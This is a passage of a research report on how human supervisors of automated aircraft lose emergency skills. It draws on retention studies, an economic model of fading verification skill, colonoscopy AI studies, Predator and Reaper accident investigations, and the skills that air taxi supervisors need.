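Part of the variation may come from initial training. Someone who stops practising after one correct attempt can't forget much before their performance becomes inadequate. Continuing to practise after getting the task right, which is called overlearning, leaves more room for forgetting. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 articles and listed the quality of initial training among the main influences on retention, along with later practice, personal differences and the complexity of the task. Tatel looked for effects of the number of training attempts and of how much people had improved, but found no clear pattern.

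How fast a skill fades also depends on the type of task. Some tasks, such as running a checklist, have a fixed sequence and a definite end, while others, such as steering, are continuous. In Tatel's analysis, skills for tasks with a definite end faded faster than skills for continuous tasks when the score combined speed and accuracy, but not when it measured accuracy alone. Most emergency procedures have a definite end and need both speed and accuracy.

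Tatel found that skills tended to fade more slowly for tasks with more separate actions and pieces of information, although one would expect the opposite because there is more to forget. People may put more effort into learning a complicated task. But the complicated tasks were also more often real ones, such as medical procedures, while the simple ones were more often laboratory exercises, so the finding is a poor reason to give supervisors longer checklists.

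Feedback and prompts can make up for some forgetting. If a control station won't send a diversion until the supervisor has chosen a landing site, a supervisor who forgets that step finds out at once. Without such feedback, a supervisor who forgets to warn a controller may not notice. Choosing a command from a menu requires only recognition, while making an unscripted radio call requires recall, which is usually harder. Reliable Robotics' menu should therefore help its remote pilots when they forget which commands exist, but it helps less with working out which command the situation calls for.

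Even occasional practice seems to help. When people had a few chances to perform the skill during the gap, their accuracy declined by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than when they had none. That is large compared with the average decline of 0.08, but Tatel found no reliable benefit for speed. Vlasblom and colleagues also found that novices lost skill faster if they did not practise after training.

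### Emergencies and the first attempt

Most of the evidence on emergency skills comes from medicine. Of the 40 articles that Vlasblom and colleagues reviewed, 39 were about medicine and one was about aviation. Of the 180 results behind Tatel's estimates for combined speed and accuracy, 150 also came from medical and dental tasks. By those estimates, people kept 69 per cent of their training gains after three months, 61 per cent after six and 46 per cent after a year.

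A moderate loss of skill can produce a very high failure rate. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues (2014) in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. The 95 per cent who failed had not forgotten everything. An operator checking whether supervisors are ready for an emergency also needs a pass mark, because an average score doesn't show how many of them could handle one.

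The military evidence is thinner. According to Tatel, Henik and colleagues (1999) found that soldiers' knowledge of procedures such as operating a tank's gun or missile launcher declined without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) wrote that astronauts, chemical operators and Army riflemen had all lost procedural skill, and that for many tasks the loss was significant within a few weeks.

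Relearning a skill is usually much faster than learning it the first time. In 1906 the researcher Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and retrained himself over 11 days. Another early researcher, Hill, tested his own typing 25 years after he had learned it and again after 50, when he was over 80. Both men had lost skill but regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it.

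Fast relearning helps before a scheduled return to work but much less in an emergency, when the first attempt may be the only one. Tatel compares resuscitation with riding a bicycle after a long break. A few wobbly seconds on a bicycle rarely matter, but the quality of the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. A supervisor whose aircraft needs a new landing site within minutes is in a similar position.

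The published averages probably understate how much worse people are on their first attempt after a gap in practice, because many researchers report one score for a whole retest, during which people are already relearning. In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people did better after the gap than at the end of training. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer. People seldom improve without practice, so some of these gains may come from relearning during the retest.

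### How often would a supervisor need to practise?

A simple calculation shows how a retention curve leads to a practice interval. The figures in this example and the next are illustrations, not measurements of supervisors. Suppose a supervisor loses half of a skill in six months and goes on losing the same proportion of what is left in every later month. The share remaining after t months is

R = 2^(−t/6).

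To keep at least 80 per cent, the supervisor must practise again when R falls to 0.8. That happens at

t = 6 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 1.9 months,

or about every two months. Keeping 90 per cent would take practice about every four weeks.

People may instead lose skill quickly at first and more slowly later. One such curve is R = (1 + t)^(−0.356), which also reaches one half at six months. The table compares it with the exponential curve and with a straight line through the same point.

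| Shape of the curve | Time until 80 per cent remains | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4 months | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Exponential | 1.9 months | 25 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Flattens with time | 0.9 months | 40 per cent | 32 per cent |

If the curve flattens, much of the loss comes early, so keeping 80 per cent of the skill takes practice roughly every four weeks, instead of every two months on an exponential curve. But a supervisor who needed to keep only 40 per cent could wait longer on the flattening curve, about a year instead of eight months. Researchers who measure a skill only at six months can't tell which curve it follows, so an operator would also need to test some supervisors after a few weeks.

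Tatel's lines start below the level people reached at the end of training, which suggests that early loss can be substantial. On those lines, accuracy falls to 80 per cent of the gain from training in under three weeks, while speed takes nearly four months to fall that far. Combined scores start below that level, at about 77 per cent. These figures are rough, but they make it hard to justify a single practice interval for every emergency skill.

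The calculation also assumes that each session restores the whole skill and that everyone forgets at the same rate. Ten Hove (2022), of the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, discusses predicting skill decay so that trainers can adapt training to the person. That could spare some supervisors unnecessary sessions, but it would require regular tests to find out who forgets fastest.

### Could real emergencies provide the practice?

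A supervisor who watches more aircraft meets more emergencies. Suppose a serious event happens once in 50,000 flight hours and a supervisor is on duty for 1,500 hours a year. A supervisor watching three aircraft would cover 4,500 flight hours a year and meet a serious event about once in 11 years. One watching fifty would cover 75,000 flight hours and meet an average of 1.5 events a year.

Giving each supervisor more aircraft doesn't increase the number of emergencies across the fleet, but fewer supervisors share them, so each one gets more experience. It also divides each supervisor's attention further. If a supervisor looked at every aircraft equally, each of three would get 20 seconds of every minute, while each of fifty would get 1.2 seconds. During an emergency with one of the fifty, someone also has to look after the other 49.

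Even 1.5 events a year is too few to keep a skill fresh. Suppose events come at random, each one fully restores the skill, and half of the skill then fades every six months. If λ is the number of events a year and k is the yearly rate of forgetting, the average share of the skill left when the next event arrives is

λ/(λ + k), where k = ln 2/0.5 ≈ 1.39.

The average is 52 per cent with fifty aircraft and 6 per cent with three. To reach 80 per cent, a supervisor would need about 5.5 events a year, which means watching about 185 aircraft.

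Even these figures overstate how much practice a supervisor gets, because emergencies differ. If there are ten equally common kinds and practice at one doesn't help with the others, a supervisor with fifty aircraft meets each kind about once in seven years. The supervisor would keep up general habits, such as setting priorities and talking to controllers, but would need a simulator to stay practised at a particular fault. Giving each supervisor more aircraft is therefore a poor way to maintain emergency skills, although it may have other advantages.

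### Why a careful organisation might let skill fade

If practice is needed so often, an operator has to decide how much to pay for. Bainbridge expected a system's good record to make training look unnecessary. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In their model, a forward-looking organisation that knows skill fades and bears the full cost of every error it misses still lets its people's skill decline.

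In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together. The checker sometimes stops working, and people then have to find the errors alone. In each period the organisation chooses how much practice and training to provide, while 15 per cent of existing skill disappears. A number called d′ measures how well people and checker together can tell an error from sound work:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G.

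K is the skill people have gained through training and practice, G is the information the checker adds, and 0.25 is what untrained people could contribute. When the checker fails, G drops to zero. If people wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors they detect is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With the weakest checker, G is 2.25. The organisation chooses to maintain a skill of 5.12, which gives 86.8 per cent detection while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With the strongest checker, G is 16. The organisation then stops routine practice and keeps only a little training, so skill settles at 0.48. Detection is 99.3 per cent while the checker works and 21.5 per cent when it first fails, which is not far above the 12.6 per cent for untrained people.

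Extra skill adds very little to a checker that already catches almost everything. By the model's formula, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 lifts detection from 53 to 87 per cent with the weak checker, but only from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent with the strong one. The skill would be very useful during a failure, but failures are too rare to justify the effort.

The organisation's choice is reasonable on average, because over a long period it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 per cent with the weak one. When the checker fails, however, it misses 41.3 per cent with the strong checker and 23.0 per cent with the weak one. It starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods its detection has almost caught up. This retraining may protect a business that faces a long outage, but it can't help a supervisor who has a few minutes to act.

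Gan and Gan propose a minimum standard that people must meet without the checker. Requiring at least 50 per cent detection at all times adds about 15 per cent to costs with the strong checker and nothing with the weak one. The standard also has to allow for retraining time. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect, they must start with about 37 per cent more skill than the minimum. Another option is to tolerate more false alarms. If people flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, detection at the start of a failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. For an aircraft, that might mean landing early whenever the monitoring software is down and something looks odd.

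Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so 21.5 per cent is not a forecast for any real job. They also assume that the checker is unavailable 20 per cent of the time, far more than one would expect of an aircraft's monitoring software. If failures were rarer, an organisation that minimised its average costs would have even less reason to maintain skill.

In the model, people contribute while the automation works, and a better checker makes that contribution less valuable. The argument therefore applies most directly to supervisors who routinely help to find faults, and less directly to those who mainly approve plans. If a supervisor matters only when the software fails, the supervisor's skill loses value when failures become rarer, but not when the software performs better between failures.

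### What happened to doctors who used AI

Gan and Gan's closest real-world comparison is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

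Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later group of patients included fewer women and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences but did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no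 other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in this way.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the software and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the increase disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

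Some inexperienced doctors in the trial did few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the months could have hidden a loss of skill. Still, after allowing for the different measures of detection, the trial's estimate for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely.

Both results could be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after the software is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software. The Polish doctors may therefore have picked up a habit of searching less widely, without forgetting what an adenoma looks like.

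The doctors in both countries also kept examining patients throughout, so neither study measured what happens when people stop doing a task. A supervisor could go years without handling a particular fault. If monitoring software failed in flight, the supervisor would be more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because they would still be used to the software's help and have no time to readjust.

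## What do Predator and Reaper accidents show about remote crews?

US military drone crews have worked from the ground since the 1980s, so their accidents provide a long record of how people control aircraft they cannot hear or feel. Few of these accidents look like cases of complacency or skill decay. Investigators more often blamed confusing consoles, incomplete training or poor crew coordination, and many accidents began with a broken part.

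The best-known of these aircraft are the Predator and the larger Reaper, also called the Predator B. A pilot flies the aircraft from a ground control station with a joystick, pedals and a forward-looking camera, while a sensor operator runs the other cameras. Often one crew near the runway launches the aircraft and hands control to a second crew, which may be on another continent.

### Human error or broken parts?

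Williams (2004) reviewed Army, Navy and Air Force accident records for the FAA in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*. He first decided whether each accident involved human factors, maintenance, aircraft failure or some combination. He then sorted the human-factors accidents by problem, such as alarms, display design, procedural errors or landing errors. Many of the records were only one sentence long, so the sorting relied partly on his judgement.

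Human factors played a part in 21 per cent of accidents with the Army's Shadow, 28 per cent with the Navy's Pioneer, 47 per cent with the Army's Hunter and 67 per cent with the Air Force's Predator. The two Army aircraft differ more from each other than either does from the Navy's, so the design of the aircraft and its controls probably matters more than which service flies it.

Many later analyses use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, applied it to 95 Predator accidents and safety incidents. An Army study that Williams cites found human error in 18 of 56 accidents, and "skill-based errors" in 22 per cent of those 18. In this system, a skill-based error is a slip in a routine action, such as moving the wrong switch. Well-practised people can make such slips, so these errors are not necessarily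 evidence of skill decay.

The share of accidents attributed to human causes also differs between studies. Williams found human factors in eight of 12 Predator accidents between late 1999 and late 2003. FlightGlobal describes an Air Force study that found mechanical failure caused 12 of 15 Predator accidents from 1997 to 2003. The periods overlap, so several accidents probably counted as human in one study and mechanical in the other. For 2004 to 2006, the Air Force study attributed 12 of 15 accidents to human factors. The human share can rise even if crews make no more mistakes than before, because fixing the engines leaves fewer mechanical accidents.

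In fiscal 2011, the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft had 13 accidents of the most serious class, or 3.8 per 100,000 flight hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that was below the F-16 fighter's rate, and an Air Force safety engineer credited improvements in design. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports 87 such accidents in a decade, with yearly totals rising from three in 2018 to nine in 2023. Without the hours flown, these counts don't show whether the accident rate rose. White (2026) reports that about 40 Reapers have crashed since US hostilities with Iran increased in 2025, but most were shot down.

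### Landing by hand and landing automatically

The Hunter and the Pioneer depend on an external pilot, who stands beside the runway and lands the aircraft with a controller like those used for model aircraft. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, its left and right are the reverse of the pilot's. The Shadow takes off from a launcher and lands automatically, so it needs no external pilot. The table gives Williams's counts. A dash means the column does not apply.

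| Aircraft | How it lands | Accidents | Involving human factors | Pilot's landing errors | Failures of automatic landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By hand, from beside the runway | 32 | 15 | 7 | – |
| Pioneer | By hand, from beside the runway or ship | 239 | 68 | 46 | – |
| Predator | By hand, through a camera | 12 | 8 | 1 | – |
| Shadow | Automatically | 24 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Global Hawk | Automatically | 3 | 1 | 0 | None known |

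Automatic landing removed pilots' landing errors, but the system sometimes failed. Landing errors account for 22 per cent of Hunter accidents and 19 per cent of Pioneer accidents, while failures of automatic landing account for 25 per cent of Shadow accidents. These percentages do not show which method is safer, because they do not include the number of landings. If Shadow crews completed many more landings per accident, automatic landing was safer despite its similar share of accidents.

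Automatic landing also left the crew with commands that could destroy an aircraft. After the landing system failed and damaged one Shadow, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's broken antenna did not receive it. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow approaching to land. The software still held the command and sent it to the second aircraft, which crashed too. The crew had skipped part of a checklist, and no display clearly showed that the command was pending.

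The Reaper has since changed from hand landing to automatic landing. *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (Rosado) describes the first test by the Air Force's operational test pilots, in February 2021. Before that, take-off and landing required a ground station within line of sight of the aircraft, according to *NY Air Guard tests new MQ-9 remote landing and takeoff capability* (Scofield, 2022). An executive at General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, told FlightGlobal that automating these phases had been proven to reduce the possibility of human error. He pointed out that most accidents happen during take-off or landing. This means automation could prevent many accidents, but it doesn't show how many the software has prevented. To measure that, the Air Force would have to compare the Reaper's accidents per landing before and after the change.

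Pilots still make errors on landing. Air Force Special Operations Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes a September 2023 landing accident in New Mexico to pilot error, poor crew coordination and environmental conditions.

### The crash near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B was patrolling the southern US border for Customs and Border Protection. A General Atomics pilot flew it from a console in a ground station in Arizona, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from a nearly identical console that could also control the aircraft.

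The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) explains that one lever had a different function at each console. Its middle position shut off the engine's fuel at the console used to fly the aircraft, but locked the camera's iris at the console used to run the camera, where crews usually left the lever in that position.

Shortly after the pilot began his second spell of flying at 3 a.m., his console froze. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching lever positions on the two consoles before switching control. He later said he was in a hurry. He skipped the checklist and switched control to the camera console at 3:32:57 with its lever still in the middle position. The fuel valve closed and the engine stopped. Four seconds after the switch, an engine warning appeared on a lower screen.

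The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The lower screen showed several warnings in no order of importance, and the station used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had dropped. The pilot thought the second console had frozen as well, so the technician cut the data link. The aircraft was then supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset route by itself, but it could not climb without engine power.

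To save its battery, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and the transponder that gave controllers its altitude. The engine could not restart automatically without the satellite link. The station lost all data at 3:35:03, about two minutes after the switch. At around 3:50 the aircraft hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

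The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, whose console lacks this lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. No Predator B simulator existed, and his records showed no training in switching consoles. He had not completed five parts of the course, including handovers in flight. Customs and Border Protection had therefore let him fly only if an instructor was in the ground station. During the emergency, the instructor was in another building, and the pilot called him on a mobile phone.

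The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. It also concluded that he was not proficient in emergency procedures, but skill decay is an unlikely explanation because nobody had taught him those procedures. Complacency is also unlikely, because he skipped the checks just after a machine had failed in front of him.

The organisations around him tolerated a known fault. The consoles had frozen 16 times since December, including twice before take-off on this flight, and staff treated the freezes as routine. A similar aircraft flown by the Coast Guard had lost its engine during a switch of control in 2004, but its crew restarted it. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, identified further underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed. Johnson and Shea called the crash ironic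 in a sense close to Bainbridge's, because relying more on autonomous aircraft makes other interactions between people and the system more important.

### What investigators blamed in other accidents

The fuel lever contributed to another loss six years later. In April 2012, a contractor crew launched a Reaper from the Seychelles, and the pilot moved the lever to a position that shut off the fuel. During the forced landing, the crew did not get the landing gear down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the pilot's limited recent experience of launches "substantially contributed" to the crash. Either retraining or a better guard on the lever might have prevented the accident.

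Other controls on the Predator were poorly designed. Switching off the autopilot meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds, and the main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's memory in flight. An Air Force analysis that Williams cites discussed such interface problems in 89 per cent of Predator accidents and named them as a cause in 44 per cent of those, or about two in five of all accidents.

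Missing sensory cues are harder to count because they often make another problem worse rather than cause the accident themselves. The Predator's camera gave pilots a view only 30 degrees wide. Shadow crews could not see their aircraft land, so an observer had to tell them when it had touched down and they could stop the engine. At Nogales, the pilot on the ground needed a display to know that the engine had stopped, which a pilot on board would probably have heard or felt.

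Handing an aircraft from one crew or console to another creates its own risks. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, treats handovers as one of three main control problems, along with reversed controls and flight automation. One Predator crew carried out the handover steps in the wrong order and switched off both the engine and the stability system. In 2009, two crew members focused too narrowly during a handover, and their Predator crashed in the Afghan mountains, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Doomed Predator*.

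Rank can also interfere with teamwork. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper that crashed into the sea in September 2023 after an inexperienced pilot made errors and an overbearing supervisor made them worse. After Nogales, the NTSB recommended having a second person in the room, but this helps only if that person and the pilot work well together.

Some accidents did involve automation. A Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft that flies a preprogrammed mission, landed at an alternate airport after a temperature problem. When the crew told it to taxi, it ran off the runway because a software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots in the mission plan. Planners typically spent three to five weeks writing and checking such a plan. Williams cites an analysis suggesting that Global Hawk operators did not monitor the planning software closely. That looks like complacency,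 but the system reported its status in hexadecimal code and showed no trends, so even a diligent operator would have had trouble following it.

In another accident, a Reaper pilot trusted the automation too little. He had just taken over the aircraft when it began climbing to a preprogrammed altitude, and he mistook the climb for a malfunction. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash*, he switched off the autopilot by selecting the landing configuration, which also disabled stall protection. He then left the nose high and the power low while he continued the handover checklist, according to AVweb's *Reaper Spins While Pilot Runs Checklist*. When the aircraft stalled, he added full power and it went into a spin. He had 767 hours on the Reaper, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

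### How much of this is complacency or skill decay?

The findings on 12 Predator and Reaper accidents since 2006, including Nogales, show a clear lack of recent practice only in the Seychelles crash. A 2016 crash might be a second case. *Pilot Errors Caused Reaper Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says the pilot set too little power and lost track of height and path while practising a landing without the engine. These errors show a lapse in flying skill but give no reason to think the pilot's skill had once been better.

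The accident that most resembles complacency happened on a Nevada test range. *Human Error Doomed Reaper*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that technicians had set up the throttle controls incorrectly and that the pilot who inspected the station did not complete the checklist that would have revealed the mistake. The pilot checked less than the standard required, as a complacent supervisor would, but he was checking the technicians' work more than any automation.

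Crews failed to direct their attention properly in several of these accidents. Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023) describes a crash in Romania in which control systems began to malfunction soon after take-off. Investigators blamed poor basic airmanship and "channelized attention", meaning that the crew concentrated on one thing and neglected others. Competing tasks also draw people's attention away from automated displays in the complacency experiments. But a crew busy with a malfunction is very different from a supervisor who has stopped looking because nothing has gone wrong.

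Other findings give too little detail about the cause. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* attributes the January 2023 crash of a contractor-operated flight in California to a pilot error that cut the connection with the aircraft. That error could have come from a bad console, poor training or haste.

The two most recent of the 12 accidents had mechanical causes. In December 2024, a Reaper lost its propeller over the Mediterranean. The pilot quickly recognised an engine failure and ditched the aircraft, and Task & Purpose reports that investigators found no error or negligence by the crew. The U.S. Air Force found that a chafed wire in the fuel control unit starved another Reaper's engine of fuel in August 2025. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) put the loss at $23.6 million. The pilot in the August accident had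 flown 19 times in the previous 30 days.

One or two cases in 12 can't establish how common skill decay is, because the 12, like the accidents Strauch collected, leave out crews who dealt with a fault in time. As with the Asiana crash, investigators also seldom have an earlier test of the pilot's skill for comparison.

More importantly, these crews had a different job from the planned supervisors. They usually flew one aircraft, did much of the work by hand and dealt with equipment that broke often. They had little chance to become complacent about highly reliable automation, so the small number of complacency cases is only weak evidence against Bainbridge. The record is much stronger evidence that a poor ground station can cause a crew to fail, and a supervisor of three air taxis would also depend on clear warnings and safe handovers.

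The Global Hawk was most like the planned aircraft, because its crew mainly monitored a flight that others had programmed, but Williams had only three accident reports for it. The Seychelles finding is also relevant to supervisors because it concerned recent experience of launches specifically. A supervisor could likewise work every day and still have little recent experience of diverting an aircraft.

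## Which skills does a supervisor need if nobody flies by hand?

The skills a supervisor needs depend on the tasks the software leaves to them. Most of these skills are mental, such as noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is and choosing a response. Official lists of remote pilots' skills cover most of them, but these lists deal with one aircraft at a time and still include some hand flying.

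### Six events

NASA's Langley Research Center based a course for remote drone pilots on a study of the job. Researchers interviewed operators, watched them during flights and broke their work down into goals and smaller steps (Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*). Instructors then put five trainees through nine simulated emergencies.

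The table breaks down six events in a similar way. It combines NASA's emergencies with the commands that Boeing and Wisk plan to let air taxi supervisors use, so it doesn't describe any single aircraft.

| Event | What the software does | What the supervisor must notice | What the supervisor can decide or command | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data link | Follows the last clearance and lands | The readings have stopped changing | Switch to a backup link, or warn the controller and the landing site | What the aircraft does without commands |
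| Degraded navigation | On NASA's drones, descends slowly and lands | The reported position disagrees with radar | Let the descent continue or end the flight sooner | Which sources of position are independent |
| Blocked landing site | May choose another site if a camera detects movement | Something is on the pad | Hold or divert | Energy left; state of the other sites |
| Change ordered by air traffic control | Keeps to its route until it gets a command | Which aircraft the controller means | Enter the new route, heading or altitude, or say that the aircraft can't comply | Radio phrases; airspace; the aircraft's performance |
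| Propulsion fault | Keeps the aircraft stable and starts a landing if the fault is critical | Power, speed or height is not as expected | Accept the landing site or choose another | How far the aircraft can fly with less power |
| Bad weather affecting many aircraft | Enforces restrictions that people have set | Conditions are approaching the limit | Stop departures and decide which aircraft land first | Weather limits; each aircraft's energy; space on the ground |

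Most of these commands are easy to give, but it is harder to recognize that one is needed and to choose the right one. In NASA's navigation emergency, a drone loses GPS and begins a slow automatic descent while the wind carries it towards the edge of its permitted area. The trainee can't rely on the position shown at the ground station and has to find the drone on a separate traffic display, which combines radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast. The trainee then decides whether to let the drone land or to stop its motors so that it falls before it reaches the boundary. Nobody would stop the motors with passengers on board, but an air taxi supervisor could also have to locate an aircraft when the usual source of its position is wrong.

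### Understanding what the software is doing

A supervisor has to know the software's modes, or the different ways it can fly the aircraft, and what makes it switch between them. Langley's avoidance software, for example, climbed or descended to avoid other traffic. A supervisor who did not know this could mistake a sudden climb for a fault, as one Reaper pilot did.

The software's limits are harder to learn because supervisors rarely see them. The same avoidance software reacted only to aircraft that broadcast their position. In one of the nine emergencies, a light aircraft that is not broadcasting appears on the separate traffic display but not at the trainee's ground station, and the trainee has to order the drone down to 200 feet. A supervisor who knew only that the software avoids traffic might wait for it to act instead of giving that order.

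Even experienced operators can misread what an aircraft is doing. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues collected comments from six Langley operators who flew simulated drones and seven who flew real ones, each with one drone at a time. Operators found it hard to see when the autopilot changed mode, where the drone would go while avoiding traffic and which emergency landing site it had chosen. At least one noticed only after the flight that the link had dropped. Operators were also unsure which traffic data to trust when it came from several tools.

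These comments are better evidence about the ground station than about the operators' skill. The station could display some information about the software's plans that the drones were not set up to send. Training can teach supervisors which modes exist, but it can't help them read a mode that the screen doesn't show.

### Choosing a plan and setting priorities

Software can compare landing sites faster than a person can. Safe2Ditch, the emergency landing software on Langley's drones, scores each site in its database by the flight time left, the site's distance and size, and how likely it is to be usable.

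A supervisor who wants to overrule that choice has little time to think. Langley required its drones to stay close enough to a landing site to land within two minutes. The planners allowed 43 seconds of cruising, 22 seconds of fast descent and 25 seconds of slow descent, which left 30 seconds to spare. Supervisors therefore need to know the options before a fault occurs, and to keep updating them as the aircraft moves.

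A supervisor of several aircraft also has to compare them all before acting on the first alert, because the order of decisions matters. Suppose bad weather closes a destination and three air taxis reach the same alternative pad together. The pad can take one aircraft every four minutes, and the three have enough energy to wait one, five and nine minutes. If the supervisor lands them in order of energy, lowest first, all three land safely, after zero, four and eight minutes. If the supervisor starts with the aircraft that can wait five minutes, the one that can wait only one minute runs out of energy before the pad is free again.

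People don't necessarily do this kind of scheduling well. In a NASA simulation of hurricane relief, 11 people each supervised six drones dropping supplies. They chose destinations and launch times, and traffic-management software rejected plans that put the drones too close together. Braun (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, reports that participants found the spacing difficult. One wanted more help choosing routes instead of "just adding minutes" until the software accepted a plan. A typical participant completed 83 per cent of the tasks and an outlier 55 per cent. Braun proposed that software suggest the launch times. Supervisors would then need less scheduling skill, but they would also have to judge the suggested times.

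Large fleets may change the job further. *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a NASA report on small drones, describes a small team that monitors the weather and marks areas as closed, after which software keeps every drone out of them. The team's work does not grow with the number of drones, but a mistake in the boundary affects all of them. This job requires less quick judgement and more care in setting up and checking a system, as an engineer would. Such care might have caught the Global Hawk's faulty taxi speed. According to the report, organisations with highly automated systems often look for engineers with broad knowledge and then teach them specific tasks, such as talking to air traffic control.

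### Talking to controllers

A supervisor who receives a new instruction from a controller has to recognise which aircraft it is for, judge whether that aircraft can comply, reply in standard phrases and enter the right command. A supervisor of several aircraft can understand the controller correctly and still command the wrong one. After a trial with two drones, Politowicz and colleagues recommended that ground stations make operators confirm which aircraft they have selected before every command.

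Air traffic controllers are unlikely to adapt their methods to supervisors at first. In the 2026 simulation by Wisk and NASA, controllers managed the autonomous traffic with existing tools, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* (2026). Supervisors therefore need much of what controllers expect pilots to know about airspace and weather, including when to tell a controller that an aircraft can't follow an instruction.

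Radio skill matters most when the supervisor can no longer control the aircraft. In the last of Langley's training emergencies, both data links fail and the drone meets other traffic on its automatic flight home. The trainee can only follow it on the traffic display and tell others by radio where it is and what it is doing.

### Leaving the software alone

Intervening can be a mistake. According to Scheff and colleagues, people sometimes override correct decisions by automation because they are uncertain, distrust the automation or can't see how it reached its decision.

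Langley tested this judgement by having trainees watch a drone avoid another aircraft and decide whether its manoeuvre was enough. In a harder version, the drone was close to the boundary of its permitted area, so avoiding the other aircraft conflicted with staying inside. The trainee had to decide which mattered more and whether the software was already dealing with the problem. An instructor can assess this skill only by including emergencies in which the right response is to do nothing, because otherwise a trainee who always intervenes will appear competent.

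### Where the official lists still assume hand flying

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Training* (2020) contains its main list of skills for remote pilots, which has nine parts: situational awareness, procedures, communication, control of the flight path through automation, teamwork, problem-solving, workload, handovers and abnormal situations. The table compares this list with the skills that the six events require. The last column is a judgement based on Boeing's description of a routine air taxi flight.

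| Skill | In ICAO's list for remote pilots? | Used on routine flights? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the software's modes and limits | Modes, yes; limits, only indirectly | Modes, often; limits, rarely |
| Diagnosing faults from instruments | Yes | Rarely |
| Choosing among contingency plans | Yes | Rarely |
| Setting priorities across a fleet | Priorities among tasks, but not among aircraft | Sometimes |
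| Radio communication | Yes | Often |
| Weather and airspace knowledge | Yes | Often |
| Knowing when not to intervene | Not as a separate skill | Rarely as a deliberate choice |

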